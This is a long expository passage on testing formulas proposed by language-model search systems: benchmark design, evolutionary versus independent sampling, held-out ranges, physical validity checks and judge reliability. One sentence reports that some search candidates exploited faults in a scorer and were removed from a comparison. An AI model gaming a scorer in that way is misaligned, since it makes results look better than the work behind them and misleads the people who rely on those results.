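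5. Choose one formula and test it once on the sealed data. If it fails, the sealed data become ordinary search data, and another attempt needs new measurements.

The sealed test involves only one candidate, so it needs no correction for the number of candidates. It still has noise, and if that noise is 1%, the test can't confirm the true gain of 0.7% in the earlier example. Reducing the noise to 0.25% takes 16 times as much data.

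When new data are expensive, the user can also run the complete search on artificial data generated from the base theory with realistic noise. The base theory is true by construction here, so any gain the search finds comes from luck and flexibility. Repeating this 20 or more times shows how large such gains usually are. This method accounts for correlations between candidates and for the search over structures without needing a correction formula, but it takes as much computing as the same number of real searches.

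### Do later generations add anything?

Papers on search systems often plot the best score so far rising from one generation to the next. That score can never fall, and it would also rise if every proposal were independent of the ones before, so the rise alone doesn't show that the system is accumulating insight. A fair test compares the search's best score with the best score from the same number of independent proposals.

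Li (2026) ran this comparison in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, using 25 problems from LLM-SRBench, a collection of equations for testing automatic discovery. Li ran each problem with three random seeds, making 75 cases, and gave every method 100 calls to the same DeepSeek language model per case. One method asked the model for independent proposals. Another showed the model its best earlier formulas and asked for improvements, as evolutionary systems do. A third told it to combine the best parts of several formulas.

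Li measured the error on data outside the training range as a fraction of the variance of the true values, and counted a case as solved if that fraction was below one millionth.

| Method | Median error outside the range | Cases solved, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Evolution from the best earlier formulas | 0.045 | 16 |
| Instructed combination | 0.200 | 11 |
| PTB-Search | 0.0000000047 | 50 |

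Evolution did no better than independent sampling. The quality of a run's first proposals predicted its success well. In about 96% of pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful run, the successful run had started with better proposals.

PTB-Search, Li's own method, breaks 100 independent proposals into their terms, adds some generic mathematical terms, and looks for the combination of up to six terms that best fits the training data, using ordinary least squares for the coefficients. Adding generations did not help. One version solved 50 cases at the start and 47, 51, 51 and 51 in the next four generations. A cruder version fell from 50 to 38, and another nearly doubled the median length of its formulas with no gain outside the training range.

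Li also froze the method and ran it on 30 new problems, where it solved 23 of 90 cases (26%), down from 67% on the first set. The new problems seem to have been harder, because a control limited to the terms of one proposal also dropped, from 17 of 75 to 5 of 90. But Li had tuned the method on the first set, so some of the drop may be a selection effect, which this kind of test is meant to expose. On the new problems, the generic terms alone solved 24 cases, one more than when they were combined with the language model's terms, so much of the success comes from conventional regression.

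The comparison used a single model and a tenth of the benchmark's standard 1,000 calls, so it could have missed a benefit that appears late in a long run. Li restricts the main conclusion to formulas built from separable terms. Results were more mixed in a test on programs for packing items into bins. On easy versions, no evolutionary method clearly beat independent sampling. On hard ones, a method that combined programs from a stored population beat independent sampling in seven cases and lost in none, while simple evolution from parents won in five and lost in three. There were only nine cases, after Li dropped two seeds because of billing and interface errors.

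Other comparisons mostly agree, though the results depend on how the budget is measured. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 recorded runs over five tasks and three evolutionary methods. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. Evolutionary prompts are long because they contain earlier candidates, so an equal number of proposals gave evolution roughly six times the token budget of independent sampling. After the researchers equalized the token budgets and removed candidates that exploited faults in the scorer, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It still led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on one task.

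*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares methods at an equal cost of $20. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. The count rose to six with a simple scheme that shows the model earlier attempts.

Some evidence does favor evolutionary search. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs for managing mobile networks, three evolutionary variants kept improving up to 64 proposals, while independent prompting gained little after the first few. However, the experiment equalized the number of proposals but not the number of tokens, and the scores came from the same 16 recordings that guided the search. ERA also beat the best of many independent attempts in most of its developers' comparisons. Evolution probably helps on some tasks, but a formula deserves no extra trust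 for coming from many generations. Its user should treat it as the best of all the candidates the search scored.

### Keeping several formulas

Li found that many combinations of terms could fit the training data almost equally well, yet their errors outside the range of that data could differ by about five orders of magnitude. When candidates fit the training data this similarly, choosing only one discards information about how uncertain the choice is.

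Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, keep a pool of up to 12 formulas. A language model proposes their forms, and a numerical program computes the evidence for each one. The evidence is the probability that the formula gives to the data, averaged over the values its constants might have had before the data were seen. Extra constants spread this average over many curves that miss the data, so they lower the evidence unless they improve the fit enough. BIC roughly approximates the same quantity for large samples. Each formula's weight is its evidence divided by the total for the pool, and the system's prediction is the weighted average of the formulas' predictions.

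For example, suppose the fitted pendulum formula had e (about 2.72) times the evidence of the cosine formula. The weights would be 73% and 27%. At 60° the two formulas nearly agree, so the weights hardly matter. At 150° they give 1.457 and 1.966, and their weighted average is 1.594, still well below the exact ratio of 1.762. But the wide gap between the formulas is a reason not to rely on either one there. Yuh and colleagues use such disagreements to choose the next experiment, picking the conditions that should provide the most information about the formulas and their constants.

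The pool also protects against dropping a good formula too early. In one run, the correct form, 1 − e^(−kx), entered the pool after nine observations and ranked first. Another formula overtook it for a time, but it later returned to first place.

To test how well the evidence works for choosing between formulas, the team gave the numerical program and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same 20 observations and the same 12 formulas, one of which was always correct. Language models can be poor judges of their own proposals. On the benchmark SciLaws-Bench, they submit worse laws than others they generate.

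| Benchmark | Correct choices by the language model | Correct choices by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| BoxingGym | 5 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| ForceBench | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| NewtonBench | 63 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| All | 172 of 217 (79.3%) | 184 of 217 (84.8%) |

Choosing the formula with the highest evidence did better overall but worse on two of the four benchmarks, so the advantage depends on the type of problem. This test used only that one formula, so it doesn't show how much the averaging contributes. In the main experiments, the full system had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks, but these were all simulations.

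The weights also depend on choices that the data do not determine. If someone allows a constant a range ten times as wide before seeing the data, the evidence for its formula can fall by about a factor of ten, even though the fit is the same. The weights also compare only the formulas in the pool, so they add up to 100% even when every formula is wrong.

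## Testing the formula outside the data that produced it

The pendulum corrections agreed up to 60° but differed at 150° because fitting determines only the sum of a formula's terms, and only where there are data. Terms that grow at different rates can offset each other within the range of the data but stop doing so outside it. For example, when x doubles, a term in x doubles but a term in x³ grows eightfold.

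### A spring that pushes outwards

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, provide an example in which the true formula is known. They compared five search systems on twelve problems from LLM-SRBench, the same collection that Li used. In the problem called PO1, an object moves on an unusual spring while a periodic force drives it. The systems had to find its acceleration from its position x and the time t. The true formula has the form

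acceleration = F0 sin t − ω0²x − ω0²x·exp(−|x|).

The team's own system, AgenticEvolve, lets a language model write and run its own analyses of the data before it submits a formula. It recovered this form exactly, with ω0² = 1.154 and F0 = 0.4226. LLM-SR returned

0.08775x³ − 1.670x − 0.1033 sin(3.120x) + 0.4243 sin(t − 0.002).

The two formulas have almost the same driving terms, so this comparison omits them. At x = 1 the spring's true contribution is −1.154 × (1 + 0.368) = −1.58, and LLM-SR's formula gives 0.088 − 1.670 − 0.002 = −1.58. But at x = 5 the true value is −1.154 × 5 × 1.0067 = −5.81, and LLM-SR's formula gives 10.97 − 8.35 − 0.01 = +2.61.

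The last column of the table is for a version of AgenticEvolve that could not run its own analyses. Its formula combines a power of x with two sine terms.

| Position x | True formula | LLM-SR | AgenticEvolve without analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| 1 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| 2 | −2.62 | −2.63 | −2.62 |
| 3 | −3.63 | −2.65 | −3.57 |
| 4 | −4.70 | −1.06 | −3.70 |
| 5 | −5.81 | +2.61 | −1.57 |

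The true spring softens as it stretches, its stiffness falling from 2.308 near the centre and levelling off towards 1.154. The cubic term in LLM-SR's formula reproduces the softening, but not the levelling off. The cubic and linear terms cancel when x² = 1.670/0.08775 = 19.03, or |x| = 4.36, and the small sine term moves the crossing to 4.39. Beyond that point the predicted force points away from the centre, so the formula predicts that an object released at x = 5 would fly off, when the real one would swing back.

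Peng and colleagues do not state how far the object moved in the data, but LLM-SR's errors allow an estimate. On test points from the same period as the search data, its typical error was 0.9% of the spread in the accelerations. The formula stays within 0.03 of the true one up to x = 2 but is off by 0.2 at x = 2.5, so the data probably extended to about x = 2.

### Choosing what to hold out

The formula in the last column passed LLM-SRBench's out-of-range test, which the benchmark calls "out-of-domain", with an error of about two billionths of the variance. It passed because the test covers few new positions. For oscillators, the test set is the last 500 of 5,000 time points, when the object is still swinging through much the same positions as before.

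A later period provides good test data when the system keeps changing, as when a reaction runs down or a population grows. When the system repeats itself, the user should instead hold out a range of the input that matters. For PO1, that means setting aside the widest swings before the search starts.

Other formulas need a whole group held out, such as every measurement from one material, patient or laboratory, since a random split would put readings from the same group in both the fitting and the test data. The number of groups also limits the evidence, because a thousand readings from one new material amount to one test of whether the formula carries over to new materials. With ten materials, the user can hold out each in turn, but must repeat the whole search each time. Refitting only the constants is not enough, because the held-out material would already have influenced the choice of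 formula.

Formulas that correct a computer simulation may compensate for errors caused by its coarse grid. Formulas scored on only one simulation, as MadEvolve's were, therefore need testing at a finer resolution.

Inputs that change together can defeat any of these designs. In three of the twelve problems, the stress in a material depends on its strain ε and its temperature T, but T equals 273 + 500ε throughout the data, including the test sets. On one of them, AgenticEvolve without analyses returned

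stress = 14.00 − 195.1ε − 305.5ε³ + 4319ε⁴.

The formula passes both tests almost perfectly although it leaves out temperature. The true formula contains a term −c(T − T0), which contributes −500c to the coefficient of ε along the line that the data follow. This contribution is −195.1, so c = 195.1/500 = 0.39. Heating an unstrained sample by 100 degrees would lower the true stress by 39 units, but the returned formula predicts no change. Peng and colleagues recognise this limit and judge formulas for these three problems only along that line. Testing the temperature dependence would require varying temperature at a fixed strain.

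### Fixing the constants and choosing the points

A test outside the original data should keep the formula's constants unchanged, because refitting them can hide the wrong functional form. For example, the pendulum formula T = T0(1 + 0.0667θ²), where T0 is the small-angle period and θ is the amplitude in radians, gives T/T0 = 1.457 at 150°, but the exact value is 1.762. Refitting the coefficient at 150° changes it to 0.762/6.854 = 0.111 and removes the error at that angle. But at 60° the refitted formula gives 1.122 instead of the exact 1.073, which is 4.5% too high.

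Some constants legitimately differ between systems, such as the stiffness of a material or the length of a pendulum. Before testing, the user should write down which constants belong to the law and which to the individual system. A few readings from the new system can then set the individual constants, and the rest can test the formula. The user fits and tests the base theory on the same readings, so that both formulas start with the same information.

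The test points should be where the competing formulas disagree, as in Yuh and colleagues' choice of experiments. At x = 2, LLM-SR's formula differs from the true one by only 0.5%, so a measurement accurate to 5% could not distinguish them. At x = 3, they differ by 27%. In a real search nobody knows the true formula, but the user can find where the candidates disagree by plotting the predictions of the formula being tested, the base theory and the other high-scoring candidates across all the conditions an experiment can reach.

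A term's effect can also be too weak to test with the available data. One of the materials formulas contains a factor that changes by only 1.2% along the line the data follow, and none of the five systems recovered it. Two of the systems returned the same sum of four powers of ε, which still passed the out-of-range test with an error close to rounding error.

### How LLM-SRBench tests for recall

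A formula that a language model remembers from a textbook may do well in every test, but its success is weak evidence that the method can find new formulas. An older benchmark uses 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the error on these equations dropped suddenly within the first few proposals, which suggests that the model was recalling formulas more than searching for them. They built 239 problems in two sets to make recall harder.

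The first set, LSR-Transform, rearranges familiar equations. A program makes one of the inputs the new output and solves for it. For example, E = ¼m(ω² + ω0²)x², the energy of an oscillator, becomes m = 4E/((ω² + ω0²)x²). The 100 original equations produced 471 versions. The team dropped 53 that the program could not solve and 307 that were too complex, which left 111. They also excluded problems that a small language model could solve without seeing any data.

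The second set, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science (later papers count 129). Each problem's equation combines known terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might contain the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, plus an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether the resulting equation was new. A numerical solver checked that the equation had a usable solution, and two subject experts reviewed it.

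The benchmark has two measures of fit. Accuracy to tolerance counts a problem as solved only if the largest relative error at any test point stays within a limit, such as 10% or 1%. Normalised mean squared error divides the mean squared error by the variance of the true values, so a formula that always predicts the mean scores 1. The two measures can disagree because a relative error becomes very large where the true value is near zero. On PO1, the conventional program PySR had a normalised error below one millionth but still missed the 0.1% tolerance.

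Symbolic accuracy measures structural recovery, or finding the terms of the true formula as well as matching its predictions. GPT-4o compares the proposed formula with the true one, with constants removed from both, and decides whether they are equivalent. It agreed with human judges on 123 of 130 sampled problems.

At the launch in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues tested four methods with three language models that are now old: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the best result on each measure, and these results sometimes came from different systems.

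| Problems | Best symbolic accuracy | Best accuracy within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 31.5% | 50.5% |
| LSR-Synth, chemistry | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| LSR-Synth, biology | 25.3% | 58.3% |
| LSR-Synth, physics | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| LSR-Synth, materials | 28.1% | 88.3% |

The 28.1% given in the paper's introduction for LSR-Synth as a whole is actually the figure for materials alone. In every row, a good fit was much more common than the right structure.

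Fit has improved a lot since then. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, automatically tuned the instructions and workflow around the language model. Their system solved 61.33% of LSR-Synth problems within 1%, averaged over three language models, compared with about 42% for the next best method in their comparison. Both figures are for test data inside the original range.

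Results for recovering a formula's structure are mixed. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, found symbolic accuracy below 10% across the methods it compared. AgenticEvolve did far better on its twelve problems, passing the out-of-range test at a 0.1% tolerance on all of them and recovering 11 structures, five with negligible extra terms. But Peng and colleagues chose problems of moderate complexity in which every term had a visible effect, and ran each method only once per problem, so their result doesn't give a success rate for the whole benchmark.

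Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) lists LLM-SR, using a large language model, at 41.1% within a 1% tolerance, and labels its figures for such earlier systems as excluding the worst 5%. This exclusion greatly affects a measure that depends on the single worst point.

A high score also does not prove that the language model's scientific knowledge was useful. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) treats LSR-Transform as possibly more open to memorisation than LSR-Synth. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) reports a different weakness in LSR-Synth. Even when an equation is new as a whole, a conventional search that ignores the variables' names may be able to find it. Measuring the language model's contribution requires comparing it with such a search.

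### Where accuracy inside and outside the range part

All the methods in the 2025 tests had larger errors outside the range than inside it. Shojaee and colleagues also found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy tended to predict better outside the range. This supports using such tests as indirect evidence that a formula has the right structure when nobody knows the true formula.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what the test changes. Peng and colleagues report 33 final formulas with the wrong structure across their five systems and twelve problems. The ratios below divide each formula's error outside the range by its error inside the range.

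| Field | Wrong formulas | Error outside divided by error inside |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 | 400 to 3,900 |
| Materials | 7 | 100 to 4,700 |
| Physics | 19 | 0.4 to 10 |
| Biology | 1 | 1.2 |

In the chemistry problems, time appears directly inside logarithms and exponentials, so the last tenth of the period tests a formula on values that were not in the fitting data. The materials test uses the highest temperatures, which were also not in the fitting data. The physics problems are all oscillators, and for six of the 19 wrong formulas the error was smaller in the later period.

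*RISR* (2026) contains a similar result for a search that used only a language model. At a tolerance of 1%, the search solved 7.75% of problems inside the range and 9.30% outside it. At 0.1%, it solved none inside and 3.10% outside. A user should therefore check what an out-of-range test changed before relying on its result.

A formula may be worth keeping even if its error grows by a large factor outside the data that produced it. On one chemistry problem, LLM-SR's error grew by a factor of 3,900 but was only about 0.3% of the spread in the true values. That may be accurate enough for predictions over the tested period, but the growth would worry someone planning to predict beyond it.

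### Good orbits and impossible forces

A test can also change the quantity being predicted. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a neural network on ten million sequences of positions. On solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

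Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, the team first trained it further on 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. They then used PySR to search for a formula that would give the network's predicted forces from the true masses and distances. They repeated this last step on five random samples of solar systems.

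PySR found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m1)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1). Three of the five did not include distance. As a control, the team applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered the correct law from every sample. The fault therefore lay in the network's force predictions, and more tests on orbits would not have revealed it.

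The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it was trained on coordinates and didn't produce formulas. PySR fitted those afterwards to the network's output. If that output follows no simple rule, the strange expressions may just be the best short summaries available. So the experiment doesn't show that formulas proposed by language models fail in this way, but it suggests a useful test for them, deriving a second quantity from the formula and measuring it. For example, a force formula for an oscillator also implies how long a free swing takes at each amplitude.

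Building known physics into a network can help researchers recover a law from it. Vafa and colleagues point to Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered the law of gravitation from a network they had designed to obey Newton's laws of motion and trained on orbits.

### Passing in one direction

Passing an out-of-range test supports a formula only in the direction tested. Suppose someone fits the period formula T0(1 + 0.0667θ²) on a one-metre pendulum and tests it on a ten-metre one, with swings up to 60°. The formula will pass, because the correction does not depend on length. The test justifies using the formula for long pendulums, but its prediction for a 150° swing is 17% too low.

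Even in the direction tested, a test supports a formula only to about the furthest point it covers. In the PO1 table, the formula from AgenticEvolve without analyses is 1.8% off at x = 3, and a measurement accurate to 2% would probably not detect that error. At x = 5 the formula gives about a quarter of the true value, and beyond 5.4 it too predicts that the object is pushed outwards.

Testing one input at a time also misses errors that appear only in combination. If a formula lacks a term proportional to both the extra strain and the extra temperature, the omission has no effect while either strain or temperature stays at its normal value. With five inputs, each at its low or high extreme, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, more than most laboratories can measure. The user should start with the combinations that will occur in the intended use, and record the tested ranges next to the formula.

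## Checking the formula against known science

A formula can fit all the available data and still contradict what scientists already know about the system. A validity check tests a formula against a known scientific requirement, such as consistent units, correct behaviour in a limit or a conservation law. These checks seldom need new measurements. A user can do most of them on paper or with a short program, and can apply them to conditions that no experiment has reached.

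### Six checks

The order below puts the cheapest checks first, except that the last one needs a look at the program as well as the formula.

1. Units: both sides must have the same units. The formula T = T0 + 0.134θ² fits a one-metre pendulum, but 0.134 has to be a time in seconds, and the theory contains no such fixed time.
2. Limiting cases: the formula must give the known result in extreme conditions. The rate of a chemical reaction must fall to zero when none of the reactant is left.
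3. Sign and monotonicity: the prediction must have the right sign and change in the right direction. A spring must pull back towards the centre, which LLM-SR's formula for the oscillator failed to do beyond x = 4.39.
4. Symmetry: a change that makes no difference to the system must make none to the prediction. The gravitational force between two bodies must stay the same when their masses swap places, but F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m1)), which PySR returned for the planets, depends on one mass only.
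5. Conservation laws: the formula must not create or destroy a conserved quantity. A piece of rubber that returns to its starting shape must not have given out more energy than it took in.
6. Constants that hide a lookup table: the formula must not store the data as numbers. A program with a separate correction for each of 40 release angles has memorised a table.

A fitted constant can take whatever units a formula needs, so the units nearly always balance in a formula that has one. The user should therefore check whether there is a physical reason for a constant with those units. For a ten-metre pendulum released from 60°, the formula in the first check adds 0.15 seconds to the small-angle period, but the true increase is 0.46 seconds.

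Language models can propose formulas that fail even in simple limiting cases. In *Constitutive scientific generative agent (CSGA)*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose laws for the stress in a deformed material. The proposed laws often gave nonzero stress for a material with no deformation, so the team added the zero-stress condition to the prompt.

Conservation laws take more work to check. Suppose a formula gives the forces that hold a rubber sheet at extensions x and y in two directions as

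fx = kx + cy and fy = ky.

Stretching the sheet by 1 in the x direction, then by 1 in the y direction, then releasing x, then y, takes work of k/2, k/2, −(k/2 + c) and −k/2, which add up to −c. If c is positive, the sheet gives out more energy than it receives in every cycle. Adding a matching term cx to fy brings the total to zero. Experiments that stretch the sheet in one direction at a time and measure the force along that direction could not reveal the fault, because both c terms are then zero.

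### Consistent with the theory but not derived from it

A formula that passes these checks is consistent with the theory but may not be derivable from it. For any positive a, the formula T0(1 + aθ²) has the right units, value at θ = 0, direction of change and left-right symmetry, but the θ² coefficient derived from mechanics is 1/16.

Extra requirements rule out some formulas but still leave more than one. If the period must also grow without limit as θ approaches 180°, the correction 1/cos^p(θ/2) still passes every check for any positive p. The cosine formula has p = 1/2, while p = 2 gives a period at 60° that is 24% too high.

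A derived formula can also fail a check. For example, the pendulum series cut off after the θ⁴ term fails at 180°. That failure only restricts the range of angles where the series can be used, and a fitted formula that fails only in a distant limit may likewise still be usable within a narrower range.

### How SciLaws-Bench scores a formula

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often accurate formulas from language models fail such checks. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems in six disciplines, drawn from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. It includes 291 published formulas for comparison. Fourteen language models each had up to 30 turns per problem to analyse data in Python and submit a formula.

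In 66 of the problems, one formula with one set of constants must fit all the data. In the other 52, the data come from several groups, such as different materials, and a few constants may vary between groups. One of these problems gives the refractive index of 11 crystals and tests the formula on three others, after fitting the constants that vary to part of each new crystal's data.

The first part of the benchmark, SciLaws-Real, uses real scientific data, including some results of scientific simulations, and has two separate scores. For fit, the team divides the submitted formula's error on held-out data, m_sub, by that of the best published formula, m_ref:

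S_N = 1 − (1/2) × m_sub/m_ref.

Negative results count as 0. A perfect formula therefore scores 1, one that equals the best published formula scores 0.5, and one with at least twice its error scores 0. Some problems use R², the share of the variance that a formula explains, where higher is better. The score is then

S_N = 0.5 + (1/2) × (m_sub − m_ref)/(1 − m_ref),

which is the same rule applied to the unexplained share. If the published formula explains 90% of the variance and the new one 94%, the unexplained share falls from 10% to 6% and the score is 0.70.

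The validity score is

S_V = a × M/N,

where N is the number of requirements on the problem's checklist and M is the number that the formula satisfies. The team took the requirements from the scientific literature. They include outputs that stay positive, rise with a certain input, approach a known limit or depend on a certain variable. The factor a is 1 unless the program hides a lookup table, copied averages of the data or too many constants. In that case a is 0, and so is the whole score. Between 0% and 9.3% of each model's submissions failed this last test. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, acts as the judge, reading the submitted program and running it at chosen inputs.

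The second part, SciLaws-Parallel, tests structural recovery, as LLM-SRBench does, but lets the model choose its own measurements. For each problem the team created a hidden law by changing the structure of a published formula. A law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake, for example, might gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. A simulator then returns

y = F(X) + α × r(X),

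where F is the hidden law with constants fitted to the real data, r is a random error drawn from that data's scatter around the law, and α is a factor of at most 1. The team chose α so that the law would account for at least 90% of the variance. The model starts with no data and may request up to ten batches of measurements.

The structure score, S_S, has five levels:

- 0 for an unrelated or invalid formula
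- 0.25 for the right variables or the general trend
- 0.5 for the published formula
- 0.75 for the published formula with most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete hidden law

### Good fit is a weak guide to validity

The table gives average scores for seven of the fourteen models, in percent. A missing formula counts as 0.

| Model | Fit (S_N) | Validity (S_V) | Structure (S_S) |
|---|---|---|---|
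| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The best models' formulas fitted the data about as well as the published ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's formulas fitted much less well than GPT-6's but had almost the same validity score. Gemini 3.5 Flash's formulas fitted better than DeepSeek-V4 Pro's but had a lower validity score.

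Huang and colleagues also compared formulas from different models for the same problem, using the 9,279 pairs in which both formulas ran and their fit scores differed. The formula with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected if fit and validity were unrelated. The share rose to 66.4% among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4, which is the gap between a formula with 0.6 times the published formula's error and one with 1.4 times that error.

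Ties pull the percentage towards 50%, and they are likely when a checklist has only a few requirements. If half of the pairs were tied, fit and validity would agree in 57% of the untied pairs. Even so, a user who knows only that one formula fits better still knows little about which is more valid.

One problem concerns how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons at different energies. The capture rate has sharp peaks, called resonances, at certain energies. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of all the models, with a fit score of 0.73, which means its error was just over half that of the best published formula. But the formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that does not appear in the data. It met two of the five requirements and failed the check for hidden tables, so its validity score was 0. A physicist could test the extra peak by looking at other measurements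 of gold near that energy, since a real resonance is a property of the nucleus and should appear in those too.

The opposite happened with the proton. The models had to predict a ratio that describes how electric charge is distributed inside it, as a function of Q², a measure of how finely an experiment probes the proton. The 37 training points had Q² of up to 1.83, and the test covered 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several forms with training errors of about 0.012, yet their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. It submitted

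(r + (1 − r)e^(−ax))/(1 + bx + cx²), where x = Q².

This formula met every requirement but had about 13% more error than the best published formula. Its fit score was 0.44, which still placed it third of the fourteen. Eight models scored 0 for fit, and seven of those had perfect validity scores. For this problem, the checklist alone could not separate a nearly competitive formula from a very inaccurate one.

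### Recovering the hidden law

GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini recovered it in none. GPT-6's average structure score was 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5's, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.7 points. It led GPT-5.5 by only about one point each in fit and validity, and both confidence intervals included zero.

Models with higher average fit scores usually had higher average structure scores too, with a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen models. But for GPT-6 alone, the correlation between the two scores across problems was only 0.06. A good fit to the real data on a given problem is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-6 recovered the hidden law.

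The model does the two tasks separately, so it can use different formulas for them. GPT-5.5 did this with the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958. On the real data it submitted a cubic trend with three seasonal terms and scored 0.78 for fit. In the simulated version, the hidden trend was exponential. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential but submitted a quadratic,

369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²,

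where x is the number of years since 2000 and the result is in parts per million. It scored 0.25 for structure. The quadratic has its minimum in late 1931 and rises again before that, so it gives 397 parts per million for 1850, about the same as for 2013. That is far outside the period it was fitted to, but the limit takes only a minute to check and shows that the formula cannot describe a steady accumulation.

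On a problem about light in crystals, by contrast, GPT-5.5 recovered the whole hidden law, n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ², where n is the refractive index and λ the wavelength. But on the real data it submitted a different kind of series and scored only 0.21 for fit. The fit score also depends on how good the published formula is. That varies between problems, which may weaken the correlation further.

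### Formulas the models already knew

Huang and colleagues measured how often the models could recall the published formulas. They described each problem's variables, with their units and typical ranges, but gave no data, and asked each model five times for the standard formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers had the same structure as the best published formula.

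All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 problems, which the team calls Canon, and none recalled it for 46, called Moat. The remaining 61 are called Mid. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1%. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 28.3% of the formulas in this benchmark, compared with 58.8% in AI Feynman, an older set of equations from Feynman's lectures.

| Result, averaged over models | Canon | Moat |
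|---|---|---|
| Fit clearly better than the published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Fit about equal to it | 49% | 16% |
| At least the published form recovered in the simulation | 92% | 61% |

Recall helped models match known formulas but not find the new terms. In every tier, they recovered the complete hidden law in 12% to 13% of cases. The clearest example is the Beer–Lambert law, under which a solution's absorbance is proportional to its concentration and to the length of the light's path. All fourteen models recovered this published form, but none found the full law with the added structure.

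The larger gains on Moat problems suggest that the models did more than repeat known formulas. But famous laws may also be harder to improve on than obscure ones, because many of them have been tested for longer. And a model that cannot produce a formula from a list of variables may still recognise its shape once it sees the data.

When someone refines an established theory, the new terms matter most. If a search returns a familiar formula with a small correction, the formula may come from the model's training data and the correction may be a guess, so the correction needs separate evidence.

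### The best formula may not be the one submitted

The models often tried a better formula than the one they submitted. Huang and colleagues recovered the intermediate formulas from the 66 single-group problems with real data and scored their fit on the held-out data. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best formula scored 0.14 higher than the one it submitted. The gap was 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several models' best formulas had similar scores, but their final scores were very different, so much of the difference between these models came from how well they chose which formula to submit.

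In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 independent attempts at each of the 118 problems with real data, then chose among the results without seeing the held-out data. Increasing the number of attempts from five to 20 raised the best available scores by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the scores of the formulas the model chose rose by less than two points.

Some of this gap is luck, since the "best" formula is the one that did best on the test data. When the model chose among five formulas, 60% of the time another of the five was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity, and better on at least one. That is lower than the 80% expected from random choice if all five were equally valid but differed in fit.

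A user can avoid part of the problem by keeping every serious candidate and applying the validity checks to all of them. Unlike held-out data, the checks don't become less reliable with reuse, unless their results are fed back into the search. The search can then produce formulas that pass the checks but aren't valid in other respects.

### How reliable the judge and the checklists are

To check the judge, five researchers with scientific training relabelled 135 submissions, containing 892 requirements, without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with their majority on 92% of the requirements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. Between pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge was at the bottom of the human range. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because majority labels contain fewer mistakes than one expert's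 labels.

That accuracy is good enough to compare averages over many problems, but less so for a decision about one formula. With the sample's six or seven requirements per submission, the judge would make at least one error in about 40% of submissions if its errors were independent. The usual rate may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. For structure, the judge matched the experts' score exactly in only two thirds of cases, though it was within one level in 98.5%. The 42% figure for GPT-6 depends on the line between the top two levels, so errors of one level there can change it.

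The checklists may also be incomplete, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because they contain only requirements found in the literature. The judge's standard procedure varies one input at a time over its observed range while holding the others at their median. A formula could therefore pass each of these tests and still behave wrongly when two inputs are high together. A user who knows the system should add requirements to the list and test combinations of extreme values.

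### An inspector for material models

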